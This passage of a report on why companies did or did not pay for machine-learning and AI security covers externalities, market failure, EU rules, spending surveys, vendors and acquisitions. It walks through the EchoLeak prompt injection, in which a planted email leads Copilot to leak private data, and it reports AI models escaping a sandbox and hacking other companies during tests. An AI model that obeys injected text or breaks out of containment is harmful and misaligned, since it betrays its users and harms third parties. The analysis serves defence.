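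P07 also estimated that adequate defence needed three or four very expensive specialists and, with everything else, cost millions of dollars a year. Few companies could justify that for a sales forecast. A vendor could have split the cost among its customers. For example, 40 customers paying $50,000 each would have covered a team that cost $2 million a year. But the vendor would have had to find 40 companies that wanted protection, and most companies had nobody like P07 who would ask for it.

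### Passing the job along

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, found similar attitudes among 15 people at European start-ups. (The paper dates the interviews to the spring and summer of 2019 but says the pandemic forced them online, so 2020 is more likely.) Four saw attacks on models as someone else's responsibility. One called them a concern for other teams, and another thought the client was the weak point. Participants didn't talk this way about ordinary security, where they assumed that passwords and servers faced threats.

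Responsibility was only one of their reasons. Seven of the 15 doubted that an attacker would have anything to gain or the ability to attack, and for some of their products they were probably right. Nine believed they already had techniques that worked as defences. Some did have defences by accident, because they had people check a model's output or retrained it on cases where it was unsure, and both can hinder an attacker. The money for this came from the budget for making the product work, so nobody would have reported it as security spending.

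Many of the security analysts in Microsoft's 2020 interviews also expected others to handle model security. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that they assumed popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against manipulation, perhaps because large companies had released them. An interviewee at an organisation that rented its machine learning expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

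Renting a language model raises the same question. The compliance specialists in *I Always Felt that Something Was Wrong* (2024) often read a provider's terms of service, but some still couldn't tell who would be responsible for a data breach. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff who monitor companies for cyberattacks, one participant asked who would be responsible if a language model's mistake let ransomware through, and suggested the vendor.

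As described earlier, NVIDIA, a supplier, argues that the software around a model should prevent attacks that reveal its training data. The model builder therefore expects the security team to protect the model, the security team expects the supplier to do it, and the supplier expects the company that built the application to do it. Each is partly right, since each can prevent some attacks that the others can't.

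### Losses that fall on other people

Unclear responsibility matters most when the people who could prevent a loss don't suffer it. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson made this argument about computer security in general in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*. He attributed poor security to perverse incentives at least as much as to weak technology.

His best example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and actually spent less on security, but they spent it more effectively. (This is another warning against judging protection by the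 size of the security budget.)

Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people may happily pay $100 for antivirus software to protect their own computer but are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on its patients' records and lets other clinics query it, and each year there is a 4% chance that somebody uses the model's answers to identify the patients. That would cost the patients $500,000 in total, through lost jobs and distress, and cost the hospital $50,000 in complaints and staff time. The expected loss is $20,000 a year for the patients and $2,000 for the hospital. Protection that always worked and cost $10,000 a year would save the patients and hospital money overall, but the hospital would lose money by buying it.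 If a court would make the hospital compensate the patients in full, the hospital's expected loss would rise to $22,000 a year and it would buy the protection.

As the theory predicts, email providers and banks worked hard on their models from early on, since a provider loses users when spam gets through and a bank often has to refund card fraud. Model theft fits the theory less well. It harms the company that owns the model, so that company has a strong incentive to prevent it. Yet most organisations in the Microsoft interviews lacked the tools to secure their models, although theft was among the attacks they feared most. Externalities can help explain why companies neglected training-data privacy, but not why they neglected theft.

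### Filters that look the same

A company that does want protection has to choose a product. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how a market can fail when only the seller knows what a product is worth. In Anderson's version, 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, are worth $1,000 each, but buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers start by offering the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a $3,000 car for that, so only the lemons come to market, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

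The same thing could happen with chatbot filters. Three vendors might each advertise that their filter stops 99% of attacks, based on tests against old attacks.

| Filter | Losses it really prevents per customer each year | What it costs the vendor per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, with researchers who keep inventing new attacks | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Decent, with regular updates | $50,000 | $35,000 |
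| Weak, a list of old jailbreaks | $10,000 | $5,000 |

Every filter is worth more to a customer than it costs to supply, so all three vendors could sell at a profit if customers could tell the filters apart. But suppose customers know only that the three kinds exist. A customer who picks one blindly can expect it to prevent $50,000 of losses, and so will pay no more than that. The strong filter costs $60,000 to supply, so its vendor leaves. The other two prevent $30,000 of losses on average, which doesn't cover the decent filter's $35,000 cost, so that vendor leaves too. Only the list of old jailbreaks is left, and customers will pay at most $10,000 for it. To an analyst who measures sales, companies would seem to care very little about protection.

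Akerlof showed that trade can stop completely. Suppose the quality *x* of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. At a price *p* of up to 2, owners offer only the cars with *x* no greater than *p*, whose average quality is *p*/2. On average, these cars are worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. Above 2, owners offer all the cars, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. Buyers would therefore lose on average at any price, so no cars are sold.

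The argument depends on sellers knowing how good their product is, and in model security they often didn't. The researchers who invented the defences described in the previous section believed they worked until somebody else broke them. Akerlof found that if buyers and sellers are equally ignorant, trade goes ahead at a price that reflects average quality. So if customers stayed away in the 2010s, the more likely reason is that they expected little from any product, or had never heard of one. The hidden-quality argument fits the crowded market after 2022 better, though none of these studies measured whether better vendors have left it.

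Sellers of good products can try to prove their quality, for example with a guarantee. A guarantee is risky for a filter vendor because all its customers may be attacked and make claims on the same day. Customers can also rely on a familiar name. Anderson observed that managers often knowingly buy second-rate products from big suppliers because they are unlikely to lose their jobs over it.

Independent testing would help if the right party pays for it. Under an early American scheme for evaluating secure computers, the government tested products that it would use itself. Later European and international schemes had the vendor pay a commercial laboratory, and vendors could shop around for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over the international scheme and found its approach unsatisfactory in every one.

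### Do these problems hit models harder?

Anderson wrote about ordinary software, and spending on its security grew despite the problems he described. Those problems could explain a lag in model security only if they were worse for models.

Divided responsibility probably weakens the incentive to pay for security. Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that incentives become as important as technical design when a system connects machines whose owners have different interests. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework, lists four groups behind a language-model application, none of which sees the whole risk: the providers of the model, the integrators who add prompts and tools, the deployers who run it, and the overseers who review it.

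If a malicious email hijacks the furniture retailer's mailbox agent, the model's developer could have trained it better, the firm that built the agent could have limited its permissions, and the retailer could have kept it away from the manager's inbox. The loss may fall on a supplier whose bank details were in the mailbox. Traditional software also comes from chains of vendors, but the flaw that Code Red exploited was an error in Microsoft's code, so it was clear that Microsoft had to write the patch.

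Hosted models also have the advantage that one provider, with far more expertise than its customers, can improve the model for all of them at once, if it has a reason to. The difficulty of judging quality probably isn't much worse for model security than it was for firewalls and other early security products, many of which buyers couldn't evaluate either. Antivirus software was easier to compare.

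The timing is also a problem for the idea that unclear responsibility caused the lag. During most of that period, responsibility was less divided than it is now. Most organisations in the Microsoft interviews built their own models and could have tested and monitored them without anyone's permission. After 2022, language models from outside suppliers spread and made responsibility harder to assign, yet spending on model security rose. Unclear responsibility may have slowed spending, but it can't have been enough to prevent it.

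### A budget that nobody owned

Card and payment fraud went through a similar stage. Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole who earlier defined the fraud-prevention market at Gartner, told Zorz (2026), in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, that fraud at first fell between departments such as risk, IT and payments, and "nobody owned the budget". Each vendor's tool did one job, such as recognising a customer's device or applying a set of rules. Care says a real market emerged once buyers realised they had to combine these signals and decide on each transaction as it happened. He finds security for AI agents very similar.

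Care's comparison comes from long experience, but it is one person's recollection, and he applies it to agents in 2026, not to the classifiers of the 2010s. He says a shared technical need created the market, but he doesn't say who ended up with the budget. Fraud also had the advantage that stolen money shows up in the accounts, while the loss from a copied model does not. Three departments that disagree about whose problem fraud is can therefore still agree on how much they lost.

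Recent surveys differ on who is in charge. In a vendor's survey described in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *State of AI Security Report*, the chief information officer led AI security at 29% of companies, the chief data officer at 17% and infrastructure teams at 15%. The chief information security officer (CISO), who normally runs security, led it at 14.5%. But nearly all of the 650 CISOs in a 2026 survey for Cisco said they were now responsible for AI governance and risk, according to Turner's *Only 6% of CISOs Have Deployed Agentic AI in Security Operations*.

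The two surveys asked different people about different things, and "governance and risk" is a broad phrase. Both results could be true if several executives at the same company each consider themselves responsible. It is also unclear who controls an agent's logins and permissions. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Most of their organisations had agents in core systems but divided responsibility for the agents' access. Managing that access is ordinary access control, but it is also among the best protections an agent can have, as the previous section explained.

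### Have rules supplied a payer?

Breach-notification laws and the payment-card standard gave many companies a reason to buy software security. The closest equivalent for models is Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to make them resilient against outsiders who try to alter the systems' behaviour. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

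The duty has not started yet. Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants and scoring people's credit, and a year later to AI built into products that already need safety approval. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that suppliers would follow weren't ready.

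| Rule | Who must act | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data | Security that suits the risk to that data | Applies since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Adversarial testing, and cybersecurity for the model | Applies since August 2025 |
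| AI Act, Article 15, listed uses | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Resilience against attacks on the model | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15, regulated products | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Resilience against attacks on the model | Starts 2 August 2028 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody; it is voluntary | Advice on managing risks, including security | Published January 2023 |

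The EU duties already in force create few new buyers of model security. Article 55 binds a small number of developers, most of which were already attacking their own models before release. The GDPR binds far more organisations but concerns personal data, so it gives the hospital in the earlier example a reason to act, but not a company whose spam filter is easily fooled. Companies do seem to pay attention to the GDPR. Bieringer and colleagues didn't ask about privacy law, yet participants often mentioned the GDPR, and one said it meant the company couldn't ignore security.

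Article 15 will settle who has to pay in the cases it covers, because it places the duty on the system's supplier. But it leaves out several of the models that outsiders attacked earliest. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but excludes the detection of financial fraud, and it doesn't include spam filters or ordinary customer-service chatbots. Article 15 also doesn't name a product, as the card standard did with firewalls, so a supplier can comply through its own engineers' work. For most of the listed uses, the supplier also checks its own compliance without an outside laboratory, which is an even weaker arrangement than the one Anderson criticised.

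The law may have had some effect before it applies, because a company that prepared for the August 2026 deadline may already have bought something. But knowledge of the rules is patchy. Among the EU staff in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, one was convinced that no regulations existed, while another thought the regulations were "showstoppers" for automating security work with language models.

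In the United States, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and its risk framework give companies a shared vocabulary but don't oblige anyone to spend. A voluntary standard can still create demand if customers write it into contracts, as the card companies did with theirs, but interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) suggest why this is difficult for AI. Some participants couldn't assure their clients that their AI systems were secure because their own vendors couldn't assure them. They also thought ISO 27001, a common certificate for a company's information security, was unsuitable for AI because it assesses a system at a single point in time. A newer international standard, ISO 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI, but a bank can't tell from the certificate whether a chatbot will resist new jailbreaks.

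Buyers may also not know what to ask for. Mink and colleagues' participants expected clients to be as unaware of attacks on models as they were themselves, so suppliers had to raise the subject and then charge for it.

Insurers have a strong incentive to judge security accurately because they pay when it fails. They could make testing a condition of cover, and Anderson mentions insurance-industry laboratories that already test equipment for their members. But insurers need to know how often attacks happen and what they cost, and hardly any company has kept those records. They also face a version of Akerlof's problem in which the buyer knows more than the seller, since a company that knows its agent has careless permissions will be the keenest to buy a policy. If the insurer raises the premium to compensate, careful companies drop out and the riskier ones remain. Akerlof used this effect to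 explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance in the 1960s.

Some insurers have avoided the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. A few specialist insurers sell separate cover, but a company with such an exclusion and no separate policy may have to pay for losses from generative AI itself.

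## What has made companies spend since 2022?

Companies have been buying protection for AI before most laws require it. Gartner expects spending on securing AI to grow 83% in 2026, to $2.8 billion, which implies about $1.55 billion in 2025. As late as January 2024, only a handful of startups had a serious product to sell.

Any of three changes to language models since 2022 could have created demand for security. Public chatbots accepted input from anyone. Retrieval and browsing then let text written by strangers reach models that those strangers couldn't query, and agents could act on a wrong output. These changes came at different times, so their dates help to separate their effects.

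### From chatbots to agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and other companies soon put language models on their own websites, where any visitor could query them.

The early losses were small. In December 2023 a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot in California agreed to sell a visitor an SUV for one dollar, and the dealer switched the chatbot off. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had misinformed him about refunds. The passenger hadn't tricked the chatbot, so this was a safety failure, not an attack. Neither case would have justified buying a security product for $50,000 a year.

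Shomo counted so few serious startups more than a year after ChatGPT's release, although guardrails were already on sale. Chatbots therefore help explain what vendors sold first, but not the $1.5 billion market two years later.

Companies also worried about what their own staff typed into other firms' chatbots. Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices in May 2023 after engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT. Such cases gave companies a reason to monitor how employees use AI. Monitoring products probably account for much of what Gartner calls AI usage control, a segment nearly as large as AI application security. Some of the new spending therefore has little to do with attacks on models.

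In 2023 developers also began connecting models to web search and companies' own files. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's emails and documents, went on general sale that November. It relies on retrieval, in which software searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Retrieval lets the model use an email that arrived this morning, but it also lets anyone who can email the employee put text into the model's prompt. Microsoft (2025) warned that the same risk arises whenever an attacker controls any part of a model's input, including a shared document or the data that a tool returns.

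The attacker's gain depends on what the model can do. Microsoft pointed out that an assistant that can send messages might send phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they came from the real account. An agent that can run commands might run the attacker's commands with the user's permissions.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey that collected 1,719 replies between 4 May and 8 June 2026, has the best data on how many companies use agents. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. About 31% of the larger organisations were scaling up coding agents, which often run the code they write.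 Respondents judged for themselves what counted as "scaling", so some of these deployments may be modest.

Spending on securing AI rose over the same year as large companies' use of agents, as we would expect if agents were creating the demand, but two rising figures are weak evidence. A better test would be whether smaller companies, whose use of agents didn't grow, also spent more on security, but Gartner's release doesn't break down spending by customer size. The growth rates of its market segments don't help either, because they all fall between 77% and 87%.

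Agents can't explain the earliest sales, because startups had customers in 2023, before many companies used agents. They better explain the growth since 2025.

### One email to Copilot

The clearest documented example of what retrieval exposes is EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot to which Microsoft gave a CVE number. Aim Security, a company that sells AI security, found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. In general terms, the attack worked like this:

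1. An attacker sends an employee an email containing text that is meant for a language model, not for the employee.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot searches the employee's emails and files for relevant passages, and some of the attacker's email is among them.
3. Copilot adds these passages to the question and gives the model everything as one stream of text.
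4. The model mistakes the attacker's sentences for instructions and picks out private information from the material it has been given.
5. The model's answer carries that information to the attacker. Microsoft's general account of such attacks gives the example of an image that the user's browser fetches from an outside server, with the stolen data included in the image's address.

The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports the researchers' claim that this was the first such "zero-click" flaw in an AI product. Copilot had protections meant to stop people from reading each other's files (Fortune, 2025), but they didn't help because Copilot was reading the employee's files on the employee's behalf, as it was designed to do.

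Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw. According to The Decoder, the company released a first fix in April 2025, but new problems appeared in May. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June, after completing the repair. The database entry from GCVE (2025) shows that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 ("high"). Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond Copilot itself and that an attacker could tamper slightly with data, but the government's analysts accepted neither point. Security managers still had to choose between the two ratings, even though the flaw had a CVE number and both scores used the same scale.

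Microsoft told Fortune that no customers were affected. According to GCVE, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation three days after publication. Microsoft runs the service, so it was in the best position to look for signs of theft, but no outsider has confirmed its statement.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, wrote that researchers had already found flaws similar to EchoLeak in a dozen products. He blamed the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The table shows which of these three conditions apply to the furniture retailer's systems and to an assistant like Copilot.

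| System | Private data | Strangers' text | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecast | Yes | No | No |
| Public chatbot with no access to customer records | No | Yes | No |
| Assistant that searches the user's mail | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, through links or images |
| Agent that reads and sends mail | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company can defend itself by removing any one of the three. Microsoft blocks some known routes for sending data out, lets customers label files that Copilot must not summarise, and makes Outlook users approve a drafted email before sending it. Microsoft prefers fixed rules like these where possible, but it also uses a filter called Prompt Shields and a technique that marks outside text as untrusted. Nasr and colleagues later defeated defences of this kind.

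Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in its own service at its own expense and told customers they didn't need to do anything. The flaw did give security managers a concrete example from a familiar product to show their finance directors, but there is no sign that it affected total security budgets. According to *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report* (Hildreth, 2025), growth in security budgets slowed from 8% in 2024 to 4% in 2025, the lowest rate in five years. IANS, a security research firm, published that figure two months after EchoLeak became public, so many companies had probably set their budgets before they heard of the flaw.

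### What security chiefs say they are buying

A year later, AI had moved to the top of the list. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that about seven in ten security chiefs in the next IANS survey called AI their top priority for new spending. In Evanta's *2026 CISO Leadership Perspectives* (2026), AI rose from outside security chiefs' top five priorities to first place in a single year.

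Overall security budgets grew much less. The IANS survey found a 5% rise, as did the *2026 Cybersecurity Study* by ISG, a technology research and advisory firm. Evanta's *CISO Priorities and Investment Trends 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of the more than 1,300 security chiefs it covered had a bigger budget than the year before. The consultancy BCG reports much faster growth, and a survey for the security vendor Exabeam, described in CISO Community's *AI drives security budget growth* (2026), reports the fastest.

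| Survey | What it found about total security budgets | What it found about AI |
|---|---|---|
| IANS, 2026 | Up 5% | About 70% put AI first for new spending |
| ISG, 2026 | Up 5% | 58% call their budgets too small for AI-related risks |
| Evanta, 2026 | Up for 40%, flat for 44%, down for 16% | 43% plan to put resources into AI |
| BCG, March 2026 | Up 12% in 2025 | Under 20% have prompt-injection detection |
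| Exabeam, 2026 | Double-digit growth for 74% | AI is the top driver and also the first target for cuts |

IANS put growth in 2025 at 4%, which conflicts with BCG's figure for the same year. Their samples differ, and nobody has reconciled the two figures. Retail and hospitality companies raised security spending from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue during 2025, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*. The article calls the change gradual, but it is a rise of nearly a third. The Exabeam figure deserves the least weight, because Exabeam sells security software and benefits if buyers think their competitors are spending heavily.

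"AI" in these answers also covers several different purchases. The IANS report highlights AI-related spending on automating the security team's own work and on managing logins and permissions. Managing permissions may limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but the automation doesn't protect a model. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reports that buyers at big companies planned to spend significantly more on monitoring employees' use of AI and on AI that finds software flaws. BCG's survey found that 35% of companies had suffered significant financial or operational harm from AI-enabled attacks, in which criminals use AI, usually against ordinary systems.

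In a March 2026 survey by the research firm ETR, 59% of organisations planned to spend more on protecting language models and generative AI. Such protection overtook cloud security as the leading area for budget growth. In the BCG survey, from the same month, fewer than a fifth of security chiefs had any way of detecting prompt injection, and only 23% monitored or logged what their agents did. Many companies evidently planned to buy protection they did not yet have.

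Some people who sell security services doubt that companies have added money for securing AI. Chris Schueler, chief executive of Cyderes, which runs security for other companies, asked every security chief he met over three months what budget they had received for it. He said in CRN's *Cyderes CEO* that "not one" had received anything extra. *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Gary Brickhouse of GuidePoint Security expects increases from 2027. Brickhouse thinks some executives first want to know how their business will use AI and what return it will bring. Both men would gain if their customers' budgets grew, but their accounts are compatible with Gartner's.

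A company with a $10 million security budget, divided in proportion to Gartner's totals, would spend about $115,000 on securing AI in 2026, roughly $50,000 more than in 2025. Its security chief can cover the increase by cancelling another product. Spending on securing AI could therefore nearly double even if every security chief Schueler met truthfully reported having no additional budget.

McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* projects that technology for managing agents could take up to 15% of security budgets by 2029, mostly through existing categories such as login management, governance and data protection. The forecast comes from a consultancy that advises companies on AI, and most of the products it describes don't secure the models themselves.

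### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-known AI security incident of 2026 happened in July, when two OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky programs, during a test of their hacking ability. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The incident involved no attack on a model, and ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change the way* attributes the escape to a misconfigured sandbox. Days later, Anthropic said its agents had also hacked companies during tests, after engineers mistakenly gave them internet access.

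The models' own developers had set them a task and failed to contain them. No outsider had poisoned, copied or tricked the models, and the systems harmed were other companies' ordinary computer systems. Accordingly, little of the advice from specialists in TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident* concerned securing the models themselves. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said, "Guardrails are etiquette, and access control is law." The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advised security chiefs to cut unnecessary permissions immediately and confirm that they could shut agents down, then to monitor agents and assign someone to respond when one misbehaves.

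There is little evidence yet that the breach changed spending. AI protection already topped ETR's list in March, and Gartner added it to its security forecast in June. Gartner's August release, published about six weeks after the breach, gives several reasons for the market's growth but doesn't mention Hugging Face. It also forecasts slower growth for 2027, at 69%, than for 2026. The 5% rise that IANS reported in September is close to the previous year's 4%, and some of its respondents may have answered before July.

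The Hugging Face breach has received attention from people who sell or finance security. *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026), an October account of security chiefs' priorities for 2027, opens with it. The account was published by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that stands to gain if the security market grows. If the breach did change spending, the effect should show up in budgets for 2027, which surveys will not measure until well into that year.

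### Confirmed losses or expected ones?

Code Red and later worms damaged working computers before Microsoft changed its priorities. The market for securing AI seems to have grown before attacks caused similar damage.

| Date | Incident or published attack | Sign of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Researchers show that text in outside material can hijack applications built on language models | Specialist startups have customers |
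| 2025 | EchoLeak, with no known victims | About $1.55 billion over the year |
| March 2026 | | Language-model protection leads planned budget growth |
| June 2026 | | Gartner adds AI protection to its security forecast |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face | |
| August 2026 | | Gartner forecasts $4.8 billion for 2027 |

Companies were already spending more than a billion dollars a year before the most famous incident, and the most carefully documented flaw had no known victims. This suggests that companies spent because they expected losses. Gartner also explains the growth by future risks, predicting that more than half of successful attacks on AI agents through 2029 will exploit weak access control or prompt injection.

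This evidence can't rule out losses that companies did not disclose. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, quoted in SC Media's commentary *AI hits critical mass*, found that 65% of organisations had experienced an incident related to an AI agent in the previous year and 35% had lost money. If the 35% refers only to organisations with an incident, about 23% of all organisations lost money. That would be a lot of confirmed harm, but an "agent-related incident" can include an agent deleting the wrong file without any attacker being involved. Such losses may have encouraged spending on managing agents' permissions in 2026, but they are less likely to explain the purchases of 2023, when few companies had agents.

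Companies may also buy security products so that they can deploy agents. Security and risk concerns are the biggest barrier to scaling up agents, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*. Suppose the furniture retailer's mailbox agent would save $90,000 a year in office work, but its security chief won't approve it without a $50,000 product to monitor it. Buying the product leaves the retailer $40,000 better off even if nobody attacks the agent. A forecasting model in 2018 needed no such approval, so a vendor could only promise to prevent losses that almost nobody had seen.

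Spending based on expectations is easier to cut. The Exabeam survey found that AI was the hardest security investment to justify and the first that companies would cut if budgets tightened. BCG found that most security chiefs expected AI to raise their budgets for only one or two more years.

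## What do companies buy now, and from whom?

By the summer of 2026, the security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu had catalogued 239 products for defending AI systems. The products' names are a poor guide to what they do. In *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*, Zeltser (2026) compares the market to a badly organised grocery store, where categories overlap and vendors name products after their ambitions.

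### What the products do

Suppose the furniture retailer has its public chatbot, its mailbox agent and a few dozen other AI tools that staff signed up for without telling anyone. An inventory product finds them by searching the company's cloud accounts, code and network traffic for models, agents and AI services, and it flags risky settings. Vendors often sell this as "AI security posture management". A related product, the AI bill of materials, lists the models, data and software in one AI system, so when someone finds a flaw in a component, the retailer can look up which of its systems contain it.

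Model scanning checks a model before a company uses it. Developers often download models that somebody else trained, and some common file formats can hold code that runs when a developer loads the file. The startup HiddenLayer (2026) says its scanner looks for malicious code, tampering and unsafe dependencies (other software the model needs). This is closer to antivirus scanning than to testing what the model has learned. A backdoor from poisoned training data is much harder to find because it adds no code to the file and only slightly changes some of the numbers that make up the model.

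Red-teaming products attack a system that is already running or nearly ready to run. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* describes Promptfoo, a startup whose product uses other models to talk to the customer's application as if they were users or attackers. When an attack succeeds, the software records it, analyses why it worked and tries a more refined version. It also looks for failures that need no attacker, such as a chatbot making a promise it has no authority to make, like waiving a bank fee.

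Guardrails filter the text going into and out of a model, with the limits described earlier. Companies often run them in an AI gateway, a single point that all their requests to models pass through. Monitoring products check the same traffic for signs of trouble, such as a long run of queries from someone who may be copying the model.

Permission products give each agent its own login and a list of what it may do, so an agent that handles a manager's mailbox no longer acts with the manager's full authority. More elaborate products check each action as the agent attempts it, and might let the agent file an invoice but stop it from forwarding a password-reset link. This access control limits the damage a hijacked model can do but doesn't make the model harder to hijack.

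### HiddenLayer

HiddenLayer raised $6 million in seed funding in 2022 and launched a product that detected attacks on machine-learning models. VentureBeat's example of such an attack was the trick that fooled Cylance's malware detector in 2019. HiddenLayer's software looked for malicious activity around a customer's model without needing access to the model or to private data. Its chief executive, Chris Sestito, presented this as an advantage over competitors and claimed that HiddenLayer was the first company to deal with threats against AI. VentureBeat named two rivals that had already raised more money, Robust Intelligence ($30 million in 2021) and Calypso AI ($13 million in 2020).

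In September 2023 HiddenLayer raised another $50 million. By then it had nearly quadrupled its staff in a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Three years later it raised $100 million, bringing its total funding to more than $155 million, according to SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*.

In its announcement of that round, HiddenLayer (2026) claims that its platform gained more than 50 new customers over the past year and that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, rose more than tenfold. SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* reports that Sestito told TechCrunch this revenue was now in the tens of millions of dollars. No outsider has confirmed these figures. If they are right, subscriptions were worth less than $10 million a year in 2025, when the company was about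 three years old and had already raised $56 million. Even $50 million in annual recurring revenue would be under 2% of what Gartner expects companies to spend on securing AI in 2026.

HiddenLayer, one of the best-funded specialists in defending models against attacks, still sells model scanning and looks for attempts to steal models. But it plans to spend its new funding on the different problem of monitoring agents as they work, especially agents that write code.

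### Promptfoo

Ian Webster started Promptfoo in his spare time while running a team that built language-model products at Discord, a chat service, because existing security tools couldn't test for prompt injection. He released it as open-source software and founded a company with Michael D'Angelo in 2024. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz invested $5 million, and a further round in July 2025 raised $18.4 million.

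On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo, an AI security startup, without giving a price. Promptfoo's earlier valuation is unclear. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives $86 million after the July 2025 funding round. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) gives $119 million and puts the round at $22 million. Both cite PitchBook, a database of private companies. The lower valuation fits better with the round size that other outlets report.

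Promptfoo had only 23 employees by then, but its tool was widely used. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write that more than 350,000 developers had used it and 130,000 were active each month. They also report users on teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, or at least 125 companies. In July 2025 only about 30 Fortune 500 companies had been running Promptfoo's commercial platform, so many of these teams were probably using the free version.

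Free tools for attacking models also existed in 2020, but the practitioners whom Boenisch and colleagues surveyed that year hardly used them. Some of Promptfoo's users may only want to check whether their chatbot gives good answers. Even so, many developers now test models in a way that almost nobody did six years earlier, and most of that testing adds nothing to sales figures.

### Who bought whom

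Several startups that sold protection for models now belong to larger companies.

| Date | Buyer | Startup | What the startup sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Testing and monitoring of models |
| 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Model scanning and security during development |
| 2025 | F5 | Calypso AI | Guardrails |
| 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Guardrails |
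| March 2026 (agreed) | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Automated red teaming |
| 2026 | Cisco | Astrix Security | Logins and permissions for agents |
| 2026 | 1Password | Apono | Access permissions |
| 2026 | Check Point | Cyata | Logins and permissions for agents |

Cisco completed its first purchase on 24 September 2024, according to its *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024). Jonathan Care, the KuppingerCole analyst who compared AI security with the early fraud market, lists the Palo Alto and F5 deals in a market report. His *Generative AI Defense* (2025) confirms that Palo Alto completed its purchase. Care mentioned the last three deals in the table to Zorz in October 2026, but his remark that Check Point "moved on Cyata" leaves it unclear whether that deal had closed.

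HiddenLayer is the only one of the three vendors in VentureBeat's 2022 article that has stayed independent. Care explains that large security companies buy AI security startups instead of building their own products because few people know both machine learning and security, the research takes years, and the startups had already shown that big customers would use their products. Large vendors can then add AI protection to customers' existing contracts. Small and medium-sized businesses mostly get it this way, so they may never choose an AI security product.

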